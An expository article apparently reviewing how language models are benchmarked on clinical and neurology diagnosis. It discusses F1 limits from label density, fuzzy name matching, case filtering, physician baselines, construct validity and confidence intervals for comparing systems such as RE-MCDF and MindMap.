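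The drop in F1 from NEEMRs to XMEMRs also depended on the method. The F1 of chain-of-thought prompting with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 38.40 to 33.90, while MAGIC with GLM-4-9B scored 36.67 on both sets. MAGIC's recall was higher on XMEMRs (38.30 against 36.67), but its precision was lower (35.17 against 36.67). If the hospital cases demanded much more reasoning, MAGIC's F1 should probably have fallen too.

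Removing the part of RE-MCDF that gives abnormal test results extra weight lowered F1 by 2.75 points on XMEMRs and 2.41 on NEEMRs. If the volume of laboratory data made XMEMRs hard, the drop should have been much larger on XMEMRs. However, RE-MCDF summarises each record before making a diagnosis, so the summary may already have left out many of the irrelevant results.

Shen and colleagues tested only small models, which tend to handle long texts less well than large ones. A larger model's score might not drop on XMEMRs, and might even rise because the model has more evidence. The published scores show that these small models matched fewer of the reference diagnoses on XMEMRs, but they don't establish that its patients are harder to diagnose.

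### How the number of diagnoses limits F1

Suppose a model gives k diagnoses for a record with L reference diagnoses. The number it gets right can't exceed the smaller of k and L. F1 equals twice the number of correct diagnoses divided by k + L, so

maximum F1 = 2 × min(k, L) / (k + L)

The table applies this formula to the average label densities of the two sets. The values of k are illustrative.

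| Diagnoses given (k) | Maximum F1, NEEMRs (L = 2.75) | Maximum F1, XMEMRs (L = 5.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

If a model made no medical mistakes but always gave two diagnoses, XMEMRs would appear much harder than NEEMRs. If it always gave five, NEEMRs would appear much harder.

This limit can't explain why RE-MCDF scored lower on XMEMRs. RE-MCDF apparently gave about three diagnoses per record on NEEMRs and six on XMEMRs, so the maximum F1 is almost the same for both (0.96 and 0.95, respectively).

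The limit also hides part of the drop for self-consistency prompting, in which a model answers several times and keeps the most common answer. With Qwen2.5, this method had an F1 of 36.06 on NEEMRs and 32.73 on XMEMRs. Judging by its recall and precision, it gave about 4.0 diagnoses per record on NEEMRs and 4.9 on XMEMRs, so the highest F1 it could have reached was 81 on NEEMRs and 94 on XMEMRs. It reached 44% of that maximum on NEEMRs but only 35% on XMEMRs. This is some evidence for Shen and colleagues' view, because the method did worse on XMEMRs even though its list length allowed a higher score there.

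The formula is exact for a single record but gives too high a limit when applied to averages. Suppose one record has one reference diagnosis and another has five, and a model gives three for each. It can get at most one right on the first and three on the second, for a total of four correct out of six given and six expected. The maximum F1 is therefore 0.67. Applied to the average of three reference diagnoses per record, the formula gives 1.0. Shen and colleagues report only average label densities, so the true limits for both sets are probably lower than those in the table.

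Extra reference diagnoses can also make a benchmark easier. Many neurology patients have hypertension, often mentioned in their past history. If 70% of the records in a benchmark list hypertension, a model that adds it to every answer will be right 70% of the time without any reasoning. Developers can measure this effect by scoring a simple program that gives the same few common diagnoses for every patient.

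### When two diagnoses count as the same

Shen and colleagues' fuzzy matching has a threshold of 0.5, but they don't say how they calculate the similarity of two names. One common measure is

similarity = 2 × characters in common / total characters in both names

The table applies this measure to pairs of Chinese disease names, since both neurology sets are in Chinese.

| First name | Second name | Similarity | Same disease? | Result at 0.5 |
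|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral infarction (脑梗死) | Cerebral infarction, older term (脑梗塞) | 0.67 | Yes | Correctly joined |
| Ischaemic stroke (缺血性脑卒中) | Haemorrhagic stroke (出血性脑卒中) | 0.83 | No | Wrongly joined |
| Migraine with aura (有先兆偏头痛) | Migraine without aura (无先兆偏头痛) | 0.83 | No | Wrongly joined |
| Parkinson's disease (帕金森病) | Parkinsonism (帕金森综合征) | 0.60 | No | Wrongly joined |
| Cerebral infarction (脑梗死) | Ischaemic stroke (缺血性脑卒中) | 0.22 | Yes | Wrongly split |
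| Bell's palsy (贝尔麻痹) | Idiopathic facial nerve palsy (特发性面神经麻痹) | 0.33 | Yes | Wrongly split |

The second row is the most worrying because ischaemic and haemorrhagic stroke differ by one character in Chinese, but clot-dissolving drugs can help a patient with an ischaemic stroke and kill one with a haemorrhagic stroke. Converting each name to the closest entry in the ICD-10 catalogue, as Shen and colleagues do, avoids some of these errors, but only if the catalogue contains similar wording. Scores rise when pairs are wrongly joined and fall when they are wrongly split, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower scores on the two sets.

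Even with exact codes, benchmark designers must decide how strictly to score answers. Bao and colleagues' system diagnosed 77.7% of gallbladder inflammation cases correctly. Of its 144 wrong answers over five runs, 103 were diagnoses of gallstones without inflammation. Accepting any gallstone disease as correct would have raised the measured accuracy to about 94%. But the distinction matters to a surgeon, who may need to operate on an inflamed gallbladder within days.

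A looser scoring rule can also shrink the gap between two competitors. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared an AI system called Doctorina with eight physicians in 150 invented consultations. Doctorina named the main reference diagnosis in 82% of them, and the physicians did in 57%. Also counting answers that matched one of the reference's alternative diagnoses raised the figures to 97.3% and 85% and cut Doctorina's lead from 25 points to about 12.

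A language model can judge whether two names mean the same disease, which avoids most spelling problems. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to merge equivalent diagnoses in their study of rare blood diseases, and two physicians then checked the merges. Qiu and colleagues used a small local model to judge 551 cases, then used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge them again. Checking one model against another is cheaper than employing physicians, but both models may make the same mistake.

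Judges also need a rule for partly correct answers. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a five-point scale for EDBench-CP, a benchmark of emergency patients with chest pain. An answer gets 4 or 5 points, which counts as correct, if its main diagnosis is the cause of the chest pain. It gets 3 if it lists the cause only as a secondary diagnosis or confuses two subtypes, 2 if it names a related disease with similar emergency treatment, and 1 if the error would change the treatment. The model doesn't have to list unrelated problems from the hospital stay, so label density affects this score much less than it affects F1.

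With their first version of the scale, an earlier judge model scored answers 0.32 points lower on average than a physician did. After they revised the scale and scored the same diagnoses again, the difference was 0.03 points. This result may overstate the agreement, because they fitted the scale to the physician's ratings and don't report a test on new answers. An average difference near zero can also hide errors that cancel out, such as one answer scored two points too high and another two points too low.

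### Removing the cases that models find easy

Some developers make a benchmark harder by running existing models on the candidate cases and dropping those the models solve. Jing, Jia and colleagues (*Beyond Classification Accuracy*, 2025) did this for Neural-MedBench, a neurology benchmark that combines brain scans with patient histories. They gathered more than 2,000 candidates from research collections, a radiology teaching site and published case reports, and dropped those with incomplete data. Two senior neurologists and a neuroradiologist then selected cases for plausibility, complexity and educational value. Finally, the team used baseline models to filter out trivial cases, leaving 120.

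The last step makes the benchmark's difficulty depend on the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of 1,000 cases, and their errors are unrelated. If the developers drop every case that A solves, 300 remain. A scores 0% on them and B still scores 70%, although the two are equally good. In practice the gap would be smaller, because models tend to fail on the same cases and A would solve some of the 300 on a second attempt. The baseline models aren't named in the main text of the Neural-MedBench paper, so readers can't tell which of the 16 tested models the filter put at a disadvantage.

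Filtering out the cases a model already solves also raises the share of faulty cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases have a wrong reference diagnosis, and a model solves 80% of the other 950 but never matches a wrong reference. Removing the 760 solved cases leaves 190 sound cases and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Records that lack the decisive evidence also pass the filter, because a model can solve them only by luck.

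| Share of tasks solved at the first attempt | Direct diagnosis | Complex diseases | Multi-turn consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 28.3% | 19.5% |
| MedGemma (a medical model from Google) | 30.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Senior physicians | 40.0% | 35.5% | 15.0% |
| Medical students | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that clinicians consistently outperform the models, but in their results GPT-5 beat the senior physicians in the multi-turn consultations and was only one answer behind on direct diagnosis. The filter also biases the comparison against the models, because it removed cases that models could solve but kept cases that only physicians could solve.

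The physicians' 40% on direct diagnosis is more puzzling. Jing and colleagues describe these as straightforward cases with classic, unambiguous signs, such as a clear tumour on an MRI. Senior physicians should solve most of them, so some of the difficulty may come from faulty reference answers or strict scoring. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores had a correlation above 0.9 with neurologists' scores. That doesn't rule out strict scoring, because a scorer that gave every answer one point less than the neurologists did would still correlate perfectly with them.

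The best evidence that Neural-MedBench tests reasoning is its error analysis. Neurologists examined 100 wrong answers and attributed 51 to faulty reasoning from findings the model had correctly identified, and 27 to misreading the scan. This is stronger evidence than low scores, but it depends on the reference diagnoses being right.

Developers who want a harder benchmark can reduce these problems by filtering cases with several models from different companies and leaving those models out of the ranking. They should also have clinicians recheck the remaining cases, since filtering leaves a higher share of faulty ones.

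### Comparing models with doctors

A human baseline is the score of clinicians who take the same test. If neurologists solve most cases from the same text, the text contains enough evidence, and the references and scoring are probably sound. A model's low score is then evidence of weak reasoning. If the neurologists also do badly, the cases may be hard or the benchmark may be faulty.

Test conditions greatly affect this baseline. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) reports that 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In results from October 2026, physicians who were allowed to look things up scored about 36% on the journal's 304 cases, according to the Chinese news report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026). Microsoft's system scored about 83%. That is far above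 both groups of physicians, but a system that scored 30% would have beaten only the first.

In neurology, the best-known comparison on hospital records is a Milan study, *Large Language Models in Neurological Practice* (Maiorana, Marceglia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers screened 56 consecutive admissions from the summer of 2023. They excluded 19 patients admitted only for treatment or observation and 9 whose diagnosis was already known, which left 28. The neurologists' admission diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in 75% of cases, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 46% for Gemini.

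These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The team used ChatGPT-3.5 and the free version of Gemini in September 2024, when GPT-3.5 was already old. *Large language models for neurology* still cites the study as evidence that general-purpose models lag behind neurologists in practice.

The comparison also favoured the neurologists. They had examined the patients in person, whereas the models had only text. The reference was the discharge diagnosis, which came from the same department, so the neurologists' first impressions could carry over into it. The experimenters also pasted one case after another into the same chat, so earlier patients could influence the models' later answers.

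The study still shows how a human baseline can expose problem cases. The neurologists were wrong about seven patients, and both models were wrong about the same seven. One patient had slurred speech that the hospital never explained, so there was no diagnosis to find. Another had inflamed brain arteries caused by the chickenpox virus, which the neurologists and both models had called an ischaemic stroke. Doctors usually need spinal fluid results to recognise this disease, and these are often not available at admission. In a third case, all three suspected a stroke or similar event, but the patient had a damaged nerve in the arm. Doctors can often tell these apart with a careful examination, so this error may have been a real failure of reasoning.

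In a newer study, the task is hard mainly because the text contains too little evidence. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,269 descriptions of seizures from published research and asked which of seven brain regions each seizure began in. The reference answer was the region surgeons had removed from patients who then had no more seizures, which is stronger evidence than a discharge diagnosis.

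| | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common region | 38.2 |
| Clinician 1 | 48.8 |
| Clinician 2 | 46.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, without examples or special instructions | 51.7 |
| GPT-4, without examples or special instructions | 52.3 |
| GPT-4, most consistent of several answers | 53.4 |

The two clinicians, both neurologists trained in epilepsy care, beat the simple guess by only about 10 points. In practice, they would also have an EEG, a scan and often a video of the seizure. A score near 50 therefore seems roughly what to expect from a short description alone. The comparison with the models is inexact, because the clinicians judged only 81 of the descriptions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may get somewhat more from the text.

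Models with similar scores also differed in their reasoning. A clinician reviewed 81 explanations from each of the two best models and rated 57% of GPT-4's as fully correct, compared with 30% of Mixtral's, although their F1 scores were less than a point apart. A model can choose the right region for the wrong reason, especially when there are only seven regions to choose from.

Longer text may not always be harder. In the same study, both models did well on very short descriptions, worse on medium ones and best on the longest. Dani and colleagues suggest that short descriptions often contain one distinctive sign, such as a visual disturbance that points to the back of the brain, and that long ones supply enough context to resolve contradictions. The content of the descriptions changed along with their length, so we can't tell from this pattern how adding normal blood results to a record would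 affect performance.

### Separating missing evidence from weak reasoning

EDBench-CP is a better way to find out why models fail. Wu and colleagues built it from 9,302 real emergency visits in MIMIC-IV and published it in November 2026. A model first receives what was known when the patient arrived, then orders examinations and tests one at a time, each at a stated price. It decides when to stop and then gives a diagnosis without a list of options. The 15 most common diagnoses cover only about a third of the visits.

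The team tested ten open models on 400 of the visits. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. The models missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lungs.

Wu and colleagues then ran each model under two more conditions. In one, it had to answer from the arrival information alone. In the other, it received the whole record at once. The share of the available benefit that a model obtains by choosing its own tests is

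(score with own tests − score on arrival) / (score with full record − score on arrival)

For example, a model that scores 2.4 on arrival, 3.3 with its own tests and 3.9 with the full record obtains 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% of the full record's benefit. Most of the ten models obtained between 40% and 80%. Their scores were close together on arrival and about twice as spread out with the full record, so the models differed mainly in how well they used the evidence.

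In 45% of the failures, the same model also failed with the full record. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these failures to faulty reasoning, such as fixating on heart failure or a single abnormal laboratory value. But they acknowledge that some visits can't be solved from the record, for example because the decisive evidence was in an image that only the radiologist saw. They don't estimate how many visits are unsolvable, so the share of failures caused by faulty reasoning is uncertain.

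Four Chinese emergency physicians averaged 2.70 points on 307 visits, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.41. This human baseline doesn't settle the question, because the physicians worked with machine-translated American records in unfamiliar software, and each saw different patients. Individual physicians missed between 26% and 50% of urgent diagnoses. It would be more useful to give physicians the full records of the visits that every model failed and ask them whether the evidence supports the reference diagnosis.

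### How current models score

Recent models do very well on neurology exams. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 answered 84.1% of 107 questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for neurology residents. *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini each scored 94.0% on 83 sample questions from the British specialist exam.

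Models now also beat doctors on some sets of real records. The medical information service epocrates reports that OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage for 67.1% of 76 emergency patients, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The physicians were furthest behind at this stage, when the least information was available, so missing evidence may make a case harder for doctors than for models.

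Bao and colleagues report the highest scores. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91.7% of their 546 emergency admissions. In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 similar admissions. The mix of diseases differed somewhat between the two groups of patients, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some of these admissions seem to have required little reasoning. For many patients with inflammation of the pancreas, Bao and colleagues' system apparently had to do little more than read the right line of the laboratory report. Its accuracy on that disease fell by 54 points when they withheld two pancreatic enzyme results, but did not change when they withheld the scan reports or the routine blood tests. All the patients also had one of only 12 diseases, whereas EDBench-CP covers every cause of chest pain except injuries.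 The gap between 91.7% and about 50% therefore reflects the choice of cases as well as models.

Only 16 of the 546 admissions were neurological, nine for meningitis and seven for bleeding around the brain. Accuracy on meningitis was between 80% and 100%, but no system averaged more than 43% on the bleeds. Bao and colleagues' own system got three of the seven right in every run. The other four may be hard to diagnose, or the text may not support their reference codes. A neurologist could find out by reading the records.

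## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

If a model names the right diagnosis for 80% of the records in a neurology benchmark, its developers will probably want to claim that it diagnoses neurology patients well. That claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its creators say it measures.

Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity in psychology in 1955 for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply it to medical benchmarks in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Developers can check whether a test covers the diseases and tasks of the field (content validity) and whether its scores predict an outside result, such as accuracy on real patients (criterion validity). They can also check whether scores are higher for models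 that are better at the skill being tested. Psychologists now treat all three kinds of evidence as support for construct validity.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with construct validity. A benchmark can have all of them and still measure the wrong thing.

| Property | Meaning | How a benchmark can have it without construct validity |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The records look like working hospital files | The files are genuine, but the input includes a letter that names the disease |
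| Reliability | Repeating the test gives nearly the same score | The model finds the same letter every time |
| Validity in other hospitals | The result also holds for other hospitals' records | Other hospitals' files contain such letters too |

### From a score to a claim about neurology

The step from "scores well on these records" to "diagnoses well in neurology" rests on four premises:

1. The records represent the patients on whom doctors would use the model.
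2. The model receives what a clinician would have at that moment.
3. The reference diagnoses are right.
4. Naming the diagnosis is the task that matters in care.

Few record sets represent neurology patients as a whole. Exclusion rules remove some patients, and the choice of hospital removes others. In the DeepSeek study by Yang and colleagues, 48 of the 50 records came from tertiary hospitals, which tend to treat more complicated cases. This selection can greatly affect a score. For example, if a model's accuracy differs between diseases, its score on a benchmark built from a ward where most patients have had a stroke will mostly reflect its accuracy on stroke cases.

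| Disease | Model's accuracy | Share of ward patients | Share of clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Epilepsy | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Headache disorders | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **79%** | **53%** |

The model is the same in both places, and only the case mix differs. If developers publish accuracy for each disease, a clinic can repeat this calculation using the share of its own patients who have each disease. The result is approximate, because people with epilepsy in a clinic may be easier or harder to diagnose than those on a ward.

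The second premise, about the input, often fails because developers build benchmarks from completed records. In the emergency admissions described earlier, accuracy fell by 14 points when models received only what staff knew on arrival. But later information doesn't always help. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, prepared two versions of the records of 184 intensive care patients, one covering the first 24 hours and one the whole stay, and removed stated diagnoses from both. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right for 64.7% of patients with the shorter version and 59.2% with the longer one, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume how the timing of the input affects a score and have to test models on the information that would be available in the intended use.

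When the reference diagnoses come from the ward itself, the third premise is doubtful, because a high score shows only that the model's diagnoses match the ward's.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because it requires studies of models in use. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg et al., 2025) cites randomised trials in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources. It also cites a study in which OpenAI's o1 outscored physicians on published cases. These results can both be true, since the models differ and a doctor can ignore a correct suggestion, and they show that a high score need not improve doctors' decisions.

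Very few studies follow a model from benchmark to routine work. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so for hospital coding in Taiwan. In a 13-week randomised trial, ten professional coders worked faster with AI help and were no less accurate. Their satisfaction varied with experience and certification, and the team concluded that accuracy alone doesn't ensure practical benefit. Evidence is even scarcer in neurology. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found no study that had evaluated a model's output within a clinical workflow.

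Poor construct validity can also make a model look worse than it is. Mehandru and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Critics replied that the test used an exam-like format, which is not how people consult a chatbot.

### Are exam scores of 92 and record scores of 44.8 comparable?

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 collections of clinical text. The highest-performing model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, according to *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, Mass General Brigham's press release for the study's journal publication in 2026. Medical Economics, in *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), took this to mean that the model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks".

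DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US licensing exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Comparing the 92 with the 44.8 therefore mixes two models, but this changes little because their BRIDGE scores are almost the same.

The more serious problem is that 44.8 is an average of accuracy, F1 and ROUGE scores, not the share of tasks or questions a model got right. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a model's text shares with a reference text, so a good answer can score low if it is worded differently. For example, "No evidence of acute infarction" and "The scan shows no fresh stroke" mean much the same but share only the word "no".

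| Type of task in BRIDGE | Main measure | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Choosing a category, such as a diagnosis | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | ROUGE | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

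The overall score depends on how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains. Differences in this mix probably also explain much of the gap between specialties. The best score was 76.0 in neurology and 22.5 in oncology, but this isn't evidence that neurology records are easier to understand.

Showing models five solved examples of each task raised the top score to 55.5, achieved by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 43.8 without examples. Five examples teach a model little medicine, but they show which labels and format the scoring requires, so some of the apparent weakness was uncertainty about the task. The tested models are also well behind those of late 2026. Wu and colleagues recommend BRIDGE as a starting point for choosing models and say that its scores don't equate to performance in a specific clinical application.

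Alaa and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the medical topic constant. They started with MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. For each question, they found ten real patient notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared under assessment and plan.

| Model | Accuracy on exam questions | Accuracy on matched patient notes |
|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% |
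| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.06, so a model's exam score barely predicted its accuracy on the notes. Models were only a little more accurate on notes matched to questions they had answered correctly. GPT-4 was right on 29% of those notes, compared with 28% of all notes, and Llama 3 was right on 56%, compared with 48%.

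These results don't prove that exams measure nothing useful. Seven models are too few for a precise correlation, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. The exam questions also came with answer options, unlike the notes, and two cases with the same diagnosis can differ in difficulty. The experiment supports testing models on records, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is for current models.

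### Scoring each step of a diagnosis

A correct final diagnosis doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Mehandru and colleagues therefore define clinical reasoning as revising beliefs when new evidence arrives, and their benchmark, ER-Reason, scores those revisions. It contains 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients from an academic hospital's emergency room. Physicians turned 194 of the cases into step-by-step tests.

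Each test starts with a short description and three to five possible diagnoses. At every step the model receives a new finding and rates how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). In an invented case of sudden headache, a CT scan that shows blood around the brain might get +2 for a burst aneurysm and −2 for migraine. Two emergency physicians rated the steps independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

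The score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. If the physicians chose +2, a model that answers +1 receives a quarter of the full penalty, and one that answers −2 receives all of it. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored 0.54. GPT-5.2 did no better with extended reasoning than without it.

The physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses agreed better, with a correlation of 0.77. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. This suggests that the physicians reasoned more like each other than like the models, though comparing a model with a consensus is not quite the same as comparing two individuals.

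When Mehandru and colleagues gave the models a physician's explanation of each finding, scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. They suggest that the models lacked a way to organise evidence more than they lacked medical knowledge. But they acknowledge that an explanation also reveals which finding matters.

ER-Reason matches its definition of reasoning better than a test of final answers would, but it can't show whether models with better step scores would also help patients more. Its scores also depend heavily on the form of the task. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning gave the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of visits, but put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of the 194 step-by-step cases, where it had a short list to rank.

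### Other hospitals, languages and years

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one successful test in another hospital is not enough to validate a model, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

Dai and colleagues trained a coding model on discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, where it reached an F1 of 0.754 on records from late 2024. At a second hospital, in Taitung, the same model reached 0.620 without retraining. The Taitung summaries less often included operation notes and pathology reports.

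Despite the drop, this model ranked first at both hospitals. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) likewise found that the ranking of 11 models in simulated consultations stayed largely stable across three outside datasets, though this is less surprising because at least one of those datasets closely resembled the original. Rankings seem to carry over to new data better than scores do when the task stays the same, but they may not carry over at all when the task changes, for example from exam questions to patient notes.

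*FoMoH* (2025) reports on a model that reads coded events instead of text. A version trained on Stanford's records did consistently worse at Columbia University's hospital than the same type of model trained on Columbia's records. Columbia's patients averaged 118.4 distinct recorded events a year and Stanford's averaged 28.6, so the two models were trained on very different record-keeping. A language model that reads notes may be less sensitive to this difference, but it still has to handle local abbreviations and templates.

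Some of the loss is easy to repair. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) applied instructions written for liver scan reports at one hospital to 1,009 reports from another. Two models scored between 0.615 and 0.691 on a composite measure of quality. Both reached about 0.77 with local terms and local example reports.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's score in one language holds in another. All 95 models in BRIDGE did worse on a Russian translation of a task than on the English original. Yet *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports steady results in ten languages on 4,917 case descriptions. Those descriptions were generated from standard medical terms and templates, so they lack most of the shorthand and odd phrasing of real notes. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a score on Chinese neurology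 records would hold for German ones.

Tests across years are rarer. *Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease* describes systems trained on cases from 2010 to 2019 and tested on cases from 2020 to 2025. The systems that included a language model kept their advantage over a simpler method on the later cases. All the cases came from one hospital, and the researchers say that testing on later cases doesn't replace testing elsewhere. In the review of Alzheimer's disease, models reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.97 on data like those used to develop them and did worse on outside data.

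### How much a small sample can show

Even if all four premises hold, the records are only a sample of the patients who might have been in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For an accuracy p on n independent records, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Accuracy | Records | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
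| 54% | 28 | ±18 points |
| 54% | 56 | ±13 points |
| 40% | 1,024 | ±3 points |

The first row is ChatGPT's result in the Milan study. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many records. The margin covers only chance variation in which records were sampled, so it doesn't account for errors in the reference diagnoses.

The formula doesn't work for a pooled F1 because that score is not an average of right and wrong answers. The diagnoses in one record also depend on each other. A model that misreads a stroke patient's scan may miss the stroke, the narrowed artery and the swelling together. Treating the roughly 2,750 reference diagnoses in NEEMRs as independent would probably make the margin of error too small. Miller found that allowing for such links tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

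The solution is to resample whole patients, a method called bootstrapping. A program draws 1,001 records at random from the 1,001 in the benchmark, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates F1 for that draw. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses 5,000 draws of whole cases and also gives a separate interval for each hospital department. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can resample this way.

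When researchers compare two systems, they should run both on the same records and analyse the difference in scores for each record. Some patients are hard for every system, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a 10-point gap between two models is more significant if both answered the same questions. For the same reason, two systems' separate error bars can overlap even though one is reliably better.

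Comparing models on a small number of patients can mislead. In a pilot with 30 patients, Zheng and colleagues reported that Qiyuan, a specialised intensive care model, led GPT-5.1 by 18 points. Their counts imply a lead of 10 points, because Qiyuan alone was right for seven patients and GPT-5.1 alone for four. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time. In the main study, with 184 patients, the lead shrank to five points and was not statistically significant.

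### Is RE-MCDF better than MindMap?

With Qwen2.5 on NEEMRs, RE-MCDF had an F1 of 44.11 and MindMap had 43.65, a lead of 0.46 points for RE-MCDF. Shen and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The results for each record would show whether chance could explain the lead, but a rough calculation is possible without them.

Suppose that F1 for a single record typically varies by about 30 points around the average, which is plausible when a system gives three diagnoses and gets one or two right. The standard error of each system's score is then about 30 / √1,001 ≈ 0.95 points. The standard error of the difference depends on r, the correlation between the two systems' results across records:

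standard error of difference = 0.95 × √(2 × (1 − r))

| Correlation between the systems (r) | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.5 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.9 | ±0.8 points |

A lead of 0.46 points would stand out from chance only if the correlation between the two systems' results were about 0.97. The systems use the same base model, so their results are surely similar, but a correlation that high would mean they gave almost identical answers. If the correlation were 0.5, the benchmark would need about 16,000 records to distinguish this lead from chance. The NEEMRs result is therefore not a good reason to prefer RE-MCDF to MindMap.

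The choice of settings is another reason for doubt. Shen and colleagues set the knowledge graph to add one candidate diagnosis because this gave the best F1 on both record sets, and they describe no separate records for choosing settings. Choosing a setting on the test records favours the developers' own system unless they tune its rivals equally carefully.

The leads on XMEMRs, 1.7 and 2.0 points over the next-best method, are more convincing. Scores for single records probably vary less there, because each record has more diagnoses. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 1.2 points if the scores vary by 20 points, and both leads exceed it. If the scores vary by 30, the margin is about 1.8, and only the larger lead exceeds it. RE-MCDF also came first with both base models on both sets, which is some evidence of a real advantage, though each record appears in two of the four comparisons.

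Comparing many systems also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Eleven systems form 55 pairs. If all eleven were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three pairs would still appear to differ. The evalci library corrects for this across every pair, including those the researchers might not have planned to report.

### Subgroups and rare diseases

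A benchmark of 1,000 records gives a fairly precise overall accuracy, but if 2% of the patients have myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, only 20 records test whether a model recognises it. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error for those 20 records is ±22 points. A high overall score is also little evidence that a model can recognise the disease, because missing all 20 cases would lower the score by only two points compared with recognising every one.

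Smaller benchmarks have this problem even with common diseases. Yang and colleagues spread their 50 records over 14 specialties, with five each for cardiology, pulmonology and gastroenterology. A model that is right on four of five cardiology records could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The same applies to age groups, or to patients who speak another language at home. With many small groups, the model will probably score unusually well or badly on at least one by chance.

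Developers can include extra records of rare diseases and then weight each disease by its real share of cases when they calculate the overall score. They can also pool rare cases from several hospitals, though this mixes different patient populations and documentation habits. For a disease with only two or three records, describing the model's answers is more honest than reporting a percentage.

### The case for an imperfect local benchmark

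Some researchers conclude that hospitals should stop looking for a score that holds everywhere. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, argues for repeated tests at each hospital that uses a model. It notes that a test on outside data is often the last check before use, because studies of deployed models are rare.

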